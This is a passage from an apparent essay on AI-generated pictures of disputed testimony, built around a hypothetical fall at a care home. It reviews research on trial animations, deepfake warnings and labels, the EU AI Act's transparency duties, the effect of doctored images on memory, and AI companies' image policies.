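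A partisan animation can look better supported than it is if its makers combine it with real evidence. At the trial in Italy over the 2007 murder of the British student Meredith Kercher, prosecutors showed an animation in which avatars of Amanda Knox and two men attacked Kercher and Knox inflicted the fatal wound. Photographs of Kercher's injuries appeared between the animated scenes. They showed how she had been hurt, but not who had done it. Norris points out that no security camera footage or definitive forensic evidence tied the accused to the events shown in the animation. The court convicted Knox and her boyfriend Raffaele Sollecito in 2009, and Italy's highest court definitively acquitted them in 2015. Nobody can tell how much the animation contributed to the conviction.

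### Whether two versions cancel out

If one side's animation sways people, showing the other side's too is an obvious remedy, but there is little evidence on whether it works. The jury that convicted James Hood saw animations from both sides, and the appeal court thought this had helped to keep the trial fair. Meyer and *Technology On Trial* showed each mock juror at most one side's animation, so their results don't establish whether a second would have cancelled the first one's effect.

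The effects of the two sides' videos would cancel out if the videos were equally persuasive. Suppose the manager starts at even odds, the resident's account has a likelihood ratio of 4, and her video wrongly multiplies the manager's odds by 1.5. If the carer's video divides them by 1.5, the odds return to 4 to 1. But if the resident's video multiplies them by 2 and the carer's divides them by only 1.25, the odds end up at 6.4 to 1, and the manager is 86% sure instead of 80%.

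Meyer's two animations had unequal effects, which is one reason to expect such imbalances. A push is also easier to show than a failed catch, because an outstretched arm can look like the end of a shove. Norris lists experiments in which the order of animated sequences affected judgements, so it might matter whose video the manager watches first. Two vivid versions could also make the manager less likely to consider a third, such as that the carer accidentally bumped into the resident.

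Bennett and colleagues' two studies offer some indirect evidence that hearing the other side's case matters more than seeing its graphics. Juries that saw the whole trial put about 63% of the blame on the girl. Students who saw only the first part, without the defence's witnesses or either side's closing arguments, put about 41% on her. That gap of more than 20 points is far larger than any effect of the simulations in either study. The students also didn't deliberate, so the missing defence evidence may not explain the whole gap. Still, for a manager who has seen the resident's video, hearing the carer's full account is probably more important than getting a matching video from her.

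Both women can now make a clip of the fall on a phone, so money is less of an obstacle to a rival version than it used to be. Bennett and colleagues cite prices of $1,000 to $4,000 per second for computer simulations in the 1990s. At those rates, a 15-second clip would have cost $15,000 to $60,000.

### From mock jurors to AI video

All these experiments used animations, graphics or models that nobody would mistake for footage of the event. No published experiment appears to have compared how people judge a disputed account with and without a realistic AI video of it. Realism could strengthen the effect by making viewers feel that they have watched the event, or weaken it if viewers distrust the video because they know how easy such videos are to make.

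Most of the participants were students, but that may matter less than it seems, because Errickson and colleagues cite research that found little difference between student mock jurors and other people. Small samples are a bigger problem. If 30% of people would acquit without a video and 40% with one, researchers need about 350 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 80 in each, roughly the number per type of aid in *Technology On Trial*, they would often miss a rise of less than 20 points. Significant results from small experiments therefore tend to exaggerate the effect, and the true odds ratio may well be lower than 5.08.

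Norris adds that mock jurors know that their verdicts have no consequences. Many of them also read a summary or a transcript, decide alone and never hear a lawyer challenge the animation. These are good reasons to doubt that the effects would be as large in court. But the same conditions make the experiments a better guide to what would happen if the resident posted her video online. Her followers would read a few lines, watch one clip and decide alone, without hearing from the carer. However, a follower may already know and trust the resident, and would believe her without the video.

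Time could also make a difference. Mock jurors usually give their verdict soon after seeing the animation, but a former colleague of the carer might see the video in March and be asked about her in June. Linda Morell tested people two weeks after they had watched expert testimony and found that they remembered it better if it had included an animation. If people also remember the animated push better than the carer's written denial, the video could have more influence in June than in March.

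## Whether a label undoes the effect

Supporters of depiction often answer worries about persuasion by proposing a label saying that AI made a picture or identifying whose account it shows. If labels worked perfectly, the resident could post her video of the push and her followers would believe her no more than if they had only read her words. Researchers have mostly tested labels on outright fakes, where a warning reduces the effect, but much of it remains.

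### A confession that nobody made

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, report three preregistered experiments, whose predictions and methods they recorded before collecting data. In the first two, Americans watched a one-minute deepfake in which John Carter, a fictional local official, seemed to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. It was made by using software to replace the face of the man in the original recording with another actor's. A control group saw the original recording with slot machine noise drowning out the incriminating words. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

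The first experiment had 175 participants. Those who saw the deepfake had read a warning that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". They still gave Carter an average guilt rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group. They also thought him less suitable for public office.

The second experiment, with 275 people, added groups who saw no warning and groups who saw only a general warning that deepfakes exist. Some groups watched the original recording with its sound intact.

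| Average guilt rating | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Original recording | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

The control group's average was −0.29, which makes it possible to estimate how much of the deepfake's effect survived the specific warning:

Effect with no warning: 2.14 − (−0.29) = 2.43

Effect with the specific warning: 0.62 − (−0.29) = 0.91

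Share that survived: 0.91 / 2.43 ≈ 37%

With only 34 to 48 people in each of these groups, that share is a rough figure.

The general warning lowered guilt ratings about as much as the specific one, but it didn't make people more likely to think that the video they saw was fake. It also lowered guilt ratings among people who saw the original recording. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings because such warnings make people distrust video in general.

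In the third experiment, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to her followers that someone had seen her eating meat, and 223 people in Britain rated whether they believed it. Those who saw the deepfake after a specific warning averaged 1.04, while those who saw the real video without one averaged 2.00. There was no control group this time, so the experiment doesn't show what people would have believed without a confession.

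Some participants didn't believe the warning, but that doesn't explain the whole effect. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned people accepted that the video was fake. Their average guilt rating was also 0.87, and 28 of them cited the video's content as a reason for thinking Carter guilty. In the other two experiments, 21 of the 47 and 15 of the 30 people who accepted the warning did the same.

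Clark and Lewandowsky point out that the study has an important weakness because participants were judging a fictional man by a deepfake that was itself part of the fiction. Film-goers will call a character a murderer while knowing that an actor plays him, and some participants may have answered in the same way. The researchers found no sign of this in participants' written explanations, but they couldn't rule it out. Participants also knew almost nothing else about Carter, so anyone who felt obliged to give an opinion had little besides the deepfake to base it on.

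### A witness who did not exist

The resident's case is closer to an accusation than to a confession. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on a deepfaked accusation, each with 1,250 people in the UK. Everyone read a short briefing about a fictional hit-and-run that had put a woman in hospital. In it, a local politician, Christian Whittaker, complained about the road and said the driver would be caught. All but a control group then watched a deepfake in which a woman told a podcast that she had seen Whittaker at the wheel. Half of the viewers first read a warning that the video "has been flagged as a deepfake" and that its content was "likely to be false".

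The warning clearly reduced belief in Whittaker's guilt, but warned viewers still thought him guiltier than people who had seen no video did. The researchers also varied the woman's accent. British viewers found her more credible with an Indian accent than with a British one, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They tentatively suggest that viewers notice the flaws in a synthetic voice more easily when they know the accent well.

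In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. Viewers thought Whittaker less guilty when the socialite accused him. On average, her reputation changed their ratings more than the deepfake warning did. The warning had a larger effect when the witness was the doctor, presumably because viewers believed her more to begin with. Even together, the warning and the fraud convictions removed only about half of the effect the doctor had on viewers who saw no warning.

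The study's design may make the remaining effect look more irrational than it was. Someone who reads that an accusation is "likely" to be false can reasonably stay a little suspicious. And people in the control group never heard anyone accuse Whittaker, so they had no particular reason to suspect him.

Neither study included a group who read the false confession or accusation as text, so the results don't show that people find a fake video harder to disregard than a fake letter. Supporters of depiction can point out that written lies also continue to influence people who have been told they are false.

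Psychologists know those traces well and call them continued influence, the effect of information on judgement after people learn that it is false. According to one theory that Spearing and colleagues discuss, people build a mental model of an event, and a correction leaves a gap in it. The briefing didn't say who was driving if Whittaker wasn't, so viewers may have gone on using the only name they had.

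If the theory is right, a label under a picture of the push should do more than report that the carer, Paula Marsh, denies it. A follower who disregards the push still needs another explanation for the resident's fall, so the label should also say that, according to Marsh, the resident missed a step.

### What a label on an illustration has to achieve

Those warnings told viewers that the content was false. An honest label on the resident's video might read "AI illustration of one person's account, disputed by the other". Viewers would learn that the picture is synthetic but that it illustrates a real person's testimony, which may be true.

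That changes what counts as success. After a warning about a fake confession, viewers should return to what they would have thought without the video. After a label on an illustration, they should return to what they would have thought after hearing the testimony alone. For the manager of the care home, that means odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a push. If an unlabelled video wrongly raises them to 6 to 1, a label could have any of these effects:

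| Effect of the label on the manager | Odds | Probability of a push |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Cancels the effect of the video exactly | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Divides the odds by 3, because the manager takes "AI" to mean "made up" | 2 to 1 | 67% |

The last outcome is as much a failure as the first, because people then believe the resident less than they would have from the words alone. A label on an illustration can therefore be too strong, which is hardly a risk when labeling a fake.

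No published experiment appears to have tested a label that identifies a depiction as one side's disputed account. Such a label might work better than the deepfake warnings because viewers don't have to put a vivid scene out of their minds, only remember who described it. It might work worse because viewers have less reason to doubt a scene based on a real woman's account, and because the label doesn't disclose that some details were invented. Someone who reads "one person's account" will probably assume that the resident described the carer's clenched jaw. A fuller label would add something like "Nobody has described the carer's face or hands."

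Even an accurate label can fail to undo the effect of the picture above it. The Arizona appeal court held that no disclaimer could cure a video that presented a sister's words as her dead brother's. A photographic scene captioned "disputed" has a milder form of the same problem, because it still shows the disputed event happening.

A proper test would compare people who saw the labelled video with people who only read the resident's account. Comparing labelled and unlabelled videos would show whether the label reduced belief, but not whether belief fell to the level that reading the account alone produces.

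### What the wording changes

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) is the closest research on wording. The researchers showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with AI images that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some labels described how the image was made, others warned that it could mislead, and some did both.

In the first of their two experiments, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, a small change that would move an average viewer to roughly the 44th percentile of people who saw no label. A label calling the image manipulated lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations. In the second experiment, a label saying that the image was AI-made and could mislead lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations, enough to move an average viewer to about the 37th percentile. The "AI-generated"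 label barely changed people's stated willingness to share a post, so the resident's video would probably spread about as fast with the label as without it.

Every image in these experiments was misleading, so it was always better for people to believe it less. A label saying that an image "could mislead people" would be unfair to a truthful resident, even though it would be accurate about the invented hands in her picture.

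Labels lower belief in true content. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study, people were less inclined to believe true claims when a labelled AI image illustrated them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found a similar effect in a random sample of British adults, half of whom saw an article labelled as AI-generated. A possible reason comes from research cited by Wittenberg and colleagues, in which people who saw an AI label on a headline assumed that AI had written the whole story and believed it less, whether or not it was true. The resident's followers could likewise take "AI-generated" to mean that AI had made up the fall.

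The same user study found that labels also made people more inclined to believe misleading claims illustrated with ordinary, human-made images. The researchers suspect that users expect a platform to label everything false, and so trust whatever has no label. This could help the carer if she posts a real photograph of the back stairs, dry and well lit. It would carry no AI label and may seem the more trustworthy of the two images, even though it would show nothing about the afternoon of the fall.

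Explaining why someone used AI may soften the distrust. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises a study by Li and Lu in which people responded better to AI news images explained as protecting someone's privacy than to those explained as saving money or given only a plain disclaimer. The images still lowered trust in the news organisation compared with photographs. "Nobody filmed the stairs" is the better kind of reason, but no study seems to have tested it on viewers.

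*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports a survey experiment with 1,601 Americans in which AI-written messages about public policies moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points. Nearly everyone who was told that an AI or a human expert had written the message believed the label, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds. That is reasonable for an argument, which is equally good whoever wrote it. But it suggests that an "AI" label may not cancel the effect of a persuasive picture either. If the resident's video persuades people by making her story easy to follow, the story will be just as easy to follow when they know how the video was made.

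### How labels get lost

In all these experiments, the researchers made sure that people could see the label. Spearing and colleagues showed theirs on its own for at least five seconds, and they note that real labels are often subtle and easy to miss. Amnesty's note on its Colombian pictures was small and in a corner. A label can also disappear before people see the picture.

| Kind of label | Who can see it | How it gets lost | How much it can hold |
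|---|---|---|---|
| Caption beside the picture | Anyone who reads it | Someone saves the picture and posts it alone | Both sides' versions |
| Words inside the picture | Most viewers | Someone crops, covers or edits them out | A short sentence |
| Provenance data in the file | People whose app displays it | Someone takes a screenshot, or a site strips the data on upload | The account, the date and the tool |
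| Invisible watermark in the pixels | Only detection software | Heavy editing can destroy it | Usually a short code |

The most durable labels tend to hold the least information. A watermark may survive cropping and show that an AI model made the picture, but it usually has no room for a note such as "the carer says she tried to catch her". At best it contains a code that links to a fuller record stored elsewhere, which viewers see only if they think to look it up.

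A picture is also more likely to lose its caption the more times it is reposted. Suppose four in five people who repost the resident's picture keep its caption. After five successive reposts, the chance that the caption is still there is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A viewer at the end of that chain is also less likely to know the resident or to have heard the carer's side.

Printing the words across the part of the picture that matters can slow the loss. Anyone can crop out a note in the bottom corner without touching the scene, but if "not stated" covers the carer's hands, cropping out the words also removes the push. Someone could still use editing software to paint new hands over the words, but that would be deliberate forgery. A pencil style is even harder to lose by accident, because any part of a cropped sketch still looks like a sketch.

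### Viewers without a label

Looking closely is a poor substitute for a label because people often cannot tell AI-generated material from authentic material. In a further study, beyond those of image and video recognition already described, Wang, Cerrone and Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and texts as authentic or AI-generated. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), participants did slightly but significantly worse than chance overall. They scored at chance for images and audio, and below chance for video and text.

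People tended to accept synthetic images and audio as genuine and to dismiss genuine video and text as fabricated. If the same were true for the incident on the back stairs, viewers could mistake an AI picture of the push for a photograph once it had lost its label, and they might reject a real video of a carer shoving someone. Legal training made no difference, and people were most confident about the medium they judged worst. The study spread 28 items over four media, so the below-chance score for video may partly reflect the researchers' choice of clips, though even a score at chance would mean that viewers were guessing.

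In all three of Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, people who thought a deepfake was fake mentioned something about the video itself, such as a visual defect, more often than they mentioned the warning. In the third, 24 of the 30 people who thought so pointed to the video, and only 6 mentioned the warning. The newest of those deepfakes dates from 2024. As generators improve and the defects disappear, viewers who see a label will have to trust it without visual evidence, and more of them may decide not to.

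False labels are a danger too. When Clark and Lewandowsky put the specific warning on the original recording of John Carter, viewers leaned towards thinking it was fake, and their average guilt rating was 1.29 instead of 2.18. Someone could discredit genuine footage of the carer by adding a convincing AI label to it.

### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, assigns different duties to the companies that provide image generators and to the people and organisations that use them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give its interpretation of these duties, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding one.

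| Who | Duty under Article 50 | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Company that provides the generator | Mark its output so that software can detect that AI made it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Law firm, charity or newspaper that makes a deepfake | Tell viewers clearly that AI made it, no later than when they first see it | 2 August 2026 |
| Private person acting in a purely personal capacity | None, even if she posts a deepfake on social media | – |
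| Platform that only hosts the picture | None, though the Commission encourages it to preserve marks and labels | – |

The later date comes from an amending law that took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Companies that ignore these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

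The Act's definition of a deepfake includes realistic depictions of events, and the Commission includes events that could plausibly have happened. A photorealistic picture of the push would probably count as a deepfake even if neither woman was recognisable. A sketch probably wouldn't, since the Commission gives a cartoon version of an image of a historical event as an example of what is not a deepfake.

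So the resident's solicitor would have to label the picture after making and publishing it, but the resident would not have to if she made and posted it herself. The company behind the assistant would still have to embed its machine-readable mark. Her followers might never see that mark, and a platform that removed it would not breach Article 50. The Digital Services Act separately requires very large platforms to reduce risks, and it lists prominent markings on such content as one measure.

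A lighter rule covers works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. Their makers must still disclose the deepfake, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The Commission says that when a deepfake is both creative and informative, the informative side should always prevail, so the ordinary duty applies. It gives realistic AI video of Holocaust scenes on social media as an example that doesn't qualify for the lighter rule. A European law firm that published something like Exhibit A-i today would have trouble claiming it, because the project was meant to inform the public about what had happened to real people.

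For some sexual images, the EU no longer relies on labels. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that generate realistic sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The ban would apply to generating a survivor's realistic picture of her own rape if the man was identifiable, even if she captioned it carefully.

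A voluntary code supplements the Act. Companies that sign it promise to make their marks as hard to remove as they can, and the code encourages them to let users add a visible label directly, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The code also offers free icons, which Dignited's *EU AI Act Now Requires Visible Labels on Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content* lists as "AI GENERATED", "AI MODIFIED" and "AI". In user tests, labels with clear text did better than icons alone.

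Viewers can't tell from any of these icons whose account a picture shows or whether anyone disputes it. An "AI GENERATED" label would look the same on the resident's honest illustration as on a video of a push that nobody had alleged.

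## Whether a picture changes the witness's own memory

Labels are there for other viewers, but the first person to see a picture of the push is the resident, who is also the main witness. A picture that changes what she remembers does harm even if she never shows it to anyone.

Psychologists have long known that information people receive after an event can alter their memory of it. *Face/Off*, a study of deepfaked films, describes a classic experiment in which people watched a recording of a car accident. Those asked about cars that "smashed" rather than "hit" estimated higher speeds and were more likely to report broken glass, though there was none.

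One explanation is that people judge where a mental image came from partly by how vivid and familiar it seems. Months later, the resident might clearly picture the carer's open palm and take that clarity as a sign that she saw it on the stairs, when she had seen it on her phone.

### Photographs edited with AI

In *Synthetic Human Memories*, a 2024 preprint published at a conference in 2025, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues directly tested how AI pictures affect memory. They gave 200 American adults two minutes to look through 24 photographs, then had them play Pac-Man for two minutes. Each participant then saw one of four versions of the set. In two of the versions, the researchers had used AI to edit 12 of the photographs, for example by changing a woman's expression or adding a military vehicle. Two of the versions showed five-second AI videos instead of stills. Everyone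 then answered questions about the original photographs and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

| What people saw the second time | False memories, out of 12 | Confidence in them |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| AI videos of the originals | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| AI-edited photographs | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| AI videos of the edited photographs | 4.6 | 5.4 |

Videos made from edited photographs doubled the number of false memories and made people more confident in them. Animating the original photographs without editing them made no clear difference, so the false details seem to matter more than the movement. Edits to people were especially misleading. Participants wrongly remembered 19% of those details after seeing the originals again, 42% after seeing edited stills and 45% after seeing edited videos. This is a concern when a picture invents the carer's expression.

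This experiment counted any wrong answer as a "false memory". Some wrong answers were presumably guesses, since people who saw the originals twice also made mistakes. People who saw the edited videos got about 2.4 more of the 12 details wrong than that group did, or about one in five. All the groups saw a label saying that the second set was "enhanced", so the experiment shows that the label didn't prevent the effect, but not whether the label reduced it.

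The resident may be less susceptible than the participants, who were remembering photographs they had seen for about five seconds each. She lived through the fall, felt something touch her back and knows that the picture came from her own words. But she might look at the picture dozens of times and have to testify a year later, while the participants saw theirs briefly and answered within minutes. She also has no visual memory of the carer's hands to compete with the picture. Pataranutaporn and colleagues didn't test people who edit their own pictures, but they recommend doing so.

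### Balloon rides that never happened

In *Why do Doctored Images Distort Memory?*, Nash, Wade and Brewer describe an experiment that Kimberley Wade and three colleagues published in 2002. Wade's team showed adults four childhood photographs of themselves, including one doctored to put them in a hot-air balloon. None had ever taken such a ride, but after repeated interviews, half described images or false memories of it. In *Doctored Photographs Create False Memories of Spectacular Childhood Events*, Johnson, Magnussen and colleagues repeated the experiment in Scandinavia, and nearly half of their participants claimed to remember the fake event.

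Only 20% of participants in the 2002 study had a full memory of the balloon ride, so "half" makes the effect sound larger than it was. This uses the standard in *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* (Brewin and Andrews, 2016), which separates a vague image from a full memory that the person is confident in. Across all the studies that tried to implant a childhood event, 47% of participants had some recollection of it and about 15% had a full memory. Brewin and Andrews suspect the true figure is lower still, because participants often trusted their "memories" less than the researchers did.

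Words can alter memory as much as pictures can. In a follow-up to the balloon experiment, a doctored photograph gave 50% of participants some recollection of the ride, while a written story gave 82% some recollection. A supporter of depiction could fairly ask why an assistant should hesitate to draw the resident's account but readily help her write a dramatic version of it. An assistant that adds a detail, such as a snarl, to her written statement creates the same problem.

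A genuine photograph can also contribute to a false memory. Researchers told people a false story about their own school days, in which they had put Slime, a toy, in a teacher's desk. According to The Psychologist, 23% of those who were given only the story formed a false memory of the prank, compared with 65% of those who also received their real class photograph. The photograph didn't show the prank, but may have helped people imagine it. An accurate picture of the back stairs could similarly help the resident imagine a hand on her back.

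Even imagining an event can make people think it more likely to have happened, an effect known as imagination inflation. Brewin and Andrews found a significant effect in 11 of 17 tests. It was usually no more than one point on an eight-point scale, and most people still thought the event probably hadn't happened. In two of the experiments they review, which compared viewpoints, the effect appeared only when people imagined the event in the third person, as an onlooker would see it. A picture of the stairs from the side would give the resident that viewpoint, though nobody has tested whether it has the same effect.

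All of these studies tried to create memories of whole events that never happened, years after they would have taken place. The resident's fall did happen, and only the details are in doubt. Adding a false detail to a real memory is probably easier than creating a false memory of a childhood balloon ride.

### Doctored video as evidence

The strongest effects come from videos that people believe are real recordings. In *Innocent But Proven Guilty*, Nash and Wade (2008) filmed students playing a gambling game with fake money, then falsely accused them of taking money they should have returned. They told every student that a video proved it and showed half of them a doctored clip.

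In the first experiment, all 30 students signed a confession. Ten of the 15 who saw the clip fully believed they had done it, but so did nine of the 15 who had only heard about the clip. In the second experiment, the researchers accused another 30 students of doing it three times, which is much harder to do without noticing. This time, 11 of the 15 who saw the clip fully believed it, compared with two of the 15 who had only heard about the clip. Nash and Wade did not accuse any group without mentioning a video, so they can't say how many people would have confessed anyway.

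Wade then tested whether a doctored video could make people testify against someone else. Sixty people played a similar game beside a member of the research team, whom the researchers later accused of cheating. They asked participants to sign a witness statement only if they had seen the cheating. According to the University of Warwick's *Fake video dramatically alters eyewitness accounts*, nearly 40% of those who watched a doctored video signed, and another 10% signed when asked again. Of those who only heard about the video, 10% signed, as did about 5% of those who heard only that the person was under suspicion. The abstract of *Can fabricated evidence induce false eyewitness testimony?* (Wade, Green and Nash, 2010) gives a smaller gap, with people who saw the video three times as likely to sign as the others. Some of the viewers who signed may have trusted the video without remembering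 any cheating.

The resident knows her video isn't a recording, but other people might not. Suppose a cleaner heard the fall and came running. If she sees the video without its label before anyone interviews her, she may say she saw Paula Marsh standing one step above the landing with her arm out.

### Whether it helps to know that a picture is artificial

Nash, Wade and Brewer studied why doctored videos affect memory. They had 60 people watch and copy simple actions, such as looking under a table. Two days later, the participants watched clips that included actions they had neither seen nor performed. Clips doctored to show the participant watching the action had by far the largest effect on what people believed and remembered doing, but clips of a stranger in a different room also had some effect. The researchers concluded that a doctored video works partly because people accept it as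 evidence and partly because it makes the action feel familiar. Knowing that AI made the picture should protect the resident against accepting it as evidence, but probably not against the feeling of familiarity.

In *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs*, Nash tested this with obvious fakes. British adults saw a photograph of the 2012 Olympic torch relay to which an artist had added protesters and riot police. Compared with people who saw the genuine photograph, they estimated that a larger share of the spectators had been protesters. A prominent note reading "This image has been Photoshopped" didn't reliably reduce the effect. However, the fake changed answers to only three of nine questions, and the study measured beliefs about a public event, not memories of a personal experience.

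Correcting a false detail after the witness has seen the picture may also fail to remove it from memory. In *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, researchers used doctored videos to convince people that they had performed certain actions, then told them the truth a few hours later. The participants' belief that they had performed the actions fell sharply, but they still had images of them that felt like memories. If the resident learns that the assistant guessed where the carer's hand was, she may stop believing that detail but still see it whenever she thinks about the stairs.

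### Before a police interview or a hearing

Police interviewers try not to suggest details to a witness. *Achieving Best Evidence*, the official guidance in England and Wales, tells them to start by asking for an account in the witness's own words and continue with open questions. They should tell the witness that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer and use leading questions only as a last resort.

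An assistant that makes a realistic picture does almost the opposite. It shows the resident a complete scene and asks her what to change. Even a careful question such as "One hand or two?" doesn't offer the answer "I couldn't see". *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* describes an experiment in which researchers made people guess at details a film had never shown, such as what someone had stolen when nobody had stolen anything. Studies of this kind find that people can later remember their own guesses as things they saw.

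This can destroy evidence that would have helped a truthful witness. Suppose, with invented figures, that residents who haven't seen a picture report feeling an open palm after 40% of pushes and 10% of failed catches. The report then has a likelihood ratio of 4. Now suppose that all of them first see a picture of an open palm, and half of them adopt that detail whatever they felt:

After a push: 50% + (half of 40%) = 70%

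After a failed catch: 50% + (half of 10%) = 55%

Likelihood ratio: 70 / 55 ≈ 1.3

The resident may be telling the truth about the palm, but her report is now very weak evidence, because an investigator can't tell whether she remembers it from the stairs or from the screen. She may also sound more certain. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe the case of Steve Titus, whom a rape victim hesitantly picked out of a set of photographs. By the time of the trial, suggestive police procedures had made her much more confident, and the court convicted him. Evidence later pointed to another man.

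The other side may also get to see the pictures and prompts, depending on the country and the type of case. Prosecutors in England and Wales must disclose material that might reasonably undermine their case or help the defence, and the police may ask a witness for relevant files on her phone. American prosecutors must hand over important evidence in their possession that favours the accused. If the resident sues for damages, the carer's lawyers can generally demand relevant electronic documents from her. US Federal Rule of Evidence 612 lets a judge order a party to produce a writing that a witness used to refresh her memory before testifying, and a lawyer could argue that the rule covers the prompts and the picture.

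Marsh's lawyer would then look for differences. If the resident's first prompt says "a hand" and her third says "both hands", the lawyer will ask when she remembered the second hand. She may have innocently changed the wording to fix a bad drawing, but the detectives who disbelieved Marie gave great weight to an equally small discrepancy. Deleting the drafts would be worse, since courts can penalise people who destroy relevant evidence. The drafts could also help the resident by showing which details she supplied before she saw any picture.

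### When drawing helps

Drawing can still help witnesses. In the 1990s, the psychologists Julien Gross and Harlene Hayne found that young children who drew an event while describing it reported more than children who only talked, without becoming much less accurate. Police interviewers sometimes ask adults to sketch a scene for the same reason. A witness who draws for herself chooses her own cues and can leave blank what she doesn't remember. But drawing doesn't protect against suggestion. Children made more false reports when researchers asked them to draw events that hadn't happened.

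AI can produce memory cues too. *MemoryDiorama* (2026) describes a system that turns people's own photographs into moving 3D scenes to help them recall the day. The system adds generated details, such as people taking photos or going for a stroll. This may be a pleasant way to remember a holiday, when it hardly matters if someone recalls a passer-by who was never there. But in a witness's account of an assault, an invented bystander could send the police looking for someone who doesn't exist.

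Some treatments for trauma also use mental images. In imagery rescripting, for example, a patient relieves distress by imagining a painful memory and then changing how it unfolds, perhaps by having someone step in to protect her. She knows that the new ending didn't happen. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that therapists could use AI to blur upsetting parts of a picture, though they didn't test this. The risk of false memories is greater when therapists try to recover memories that a patient doesn't have. *Remembering what did not happen*, a review of research on hypnosis, lists such therapy among the practices that may lead to false memories.

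A resident with nightmares about the stairs shouldn't have to put off treatment to protect a court case. Prosecutors' guidance in England and Wales says therapy should not be delayed for the investigation. But generating pictures alone at night is different from working with a therapist, who can keep notes, watch how she reacts and avoid suggesting details.

### What to tell the user first

A warning that AI can invent details probably won't protect the resident's memory once she has seen them, so the assistant should speak up before it draws anything. It could write:

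> If the police, a lawyer or an employer may ask you about this, it's best to write down what you remember before you look at any picture, including what you didn't see, and to keep a dated copy. A picture will contain details you didn't give, and you may later remember them as real. Other people in the case may be able to ask for your pictures and messages, so it's important not to delete them. If you have a lawyer or a police contact, it's best to speak to them first.

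The assistant can then help her write the account, asking open questions and leaving any gaps unfilled. Her written account can't stop a later picture from changing her memory, but an investigator can compare it with her later testimony. If she has already given a recorded statement, the picture can do less damage, though she may still have to answer questions at a trial.

If she is waiting for an interview and still wants a picture, the assistant should suggest that she sketch the stairs herself or wait until after the interview. If she has no plans to make a complaint, the choice is more clearly hers, but she should know that she might decide to make one later, after the picture has affected her memory.

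## Writing a rule for AI assistants that can be tested

An assistant that has warned the resident about her memory still has to decide what it may draw. AI companies' published rules on real people, violence and deception settle part of this. But the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't mention testimony, so a developer who wants an assistant to handle the fall on the stairs consistently would have to write a more specific rule.

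### What the companies' rules cover

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", and specifically mention photorealistic images. A realistic picture of Paula Marsh on the stairs would probably break this rule, and a stick figure wouldn't. It is less clear whether a realistic picture with a clear label would break it, because the label might prevent the confusion. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) adds that users may not edit a picture of a real person without that person's explicit consent, and may not hide the use of AI.

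OpenAI prohibits harassment and defamation. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* doesn't mention defamation but prohibits "deceptive or misleading information" about people or events. The version quoted here took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. The policy covers text and code as well as pictures, so it also applies when Claude writes a prompt for another company's image generator.

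Anthropic has relaxed its rules on violence. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) barred violent or gory content "inspired by real acts of violence", which could have blocked a drawing of a massacre based on a survivor's account. The current policy forbids users from promoting, trivialising or glorifying graphic or sexual violence, so a sober illustration is more likely to be allowed. It still bans depictions of sex acts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, prohibits extreme gore and depictions of non-consensual sex, with exceptions for contexts such as history and news.

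The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy forbids impersonating people in order to deceive, but lets Google make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons. According to ConductAtlas, Midjourney, the image generator used for Exhibit A-i, tells users not to make images that "deceive or defraud anyone". The resident could show her picture to her daughter without breaking that rule, but her nephew would break it by passing the picture off as security footage.

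OpenAI's *Model Spec* has the clearest published rule on even-handedness. It tells the assistant to apply the same standards to similar situations. For example, if two students, Mike and Maria, submit the same proof of Pythagoras' theorem, they should get the same score. It also tells the assistant to generally present views from any point on a spectrum of opinion. But whether Marsh pushed the resident is a question of fact, and the *Model Spec* has no similar example in which an accuser and an accused both want a picture.

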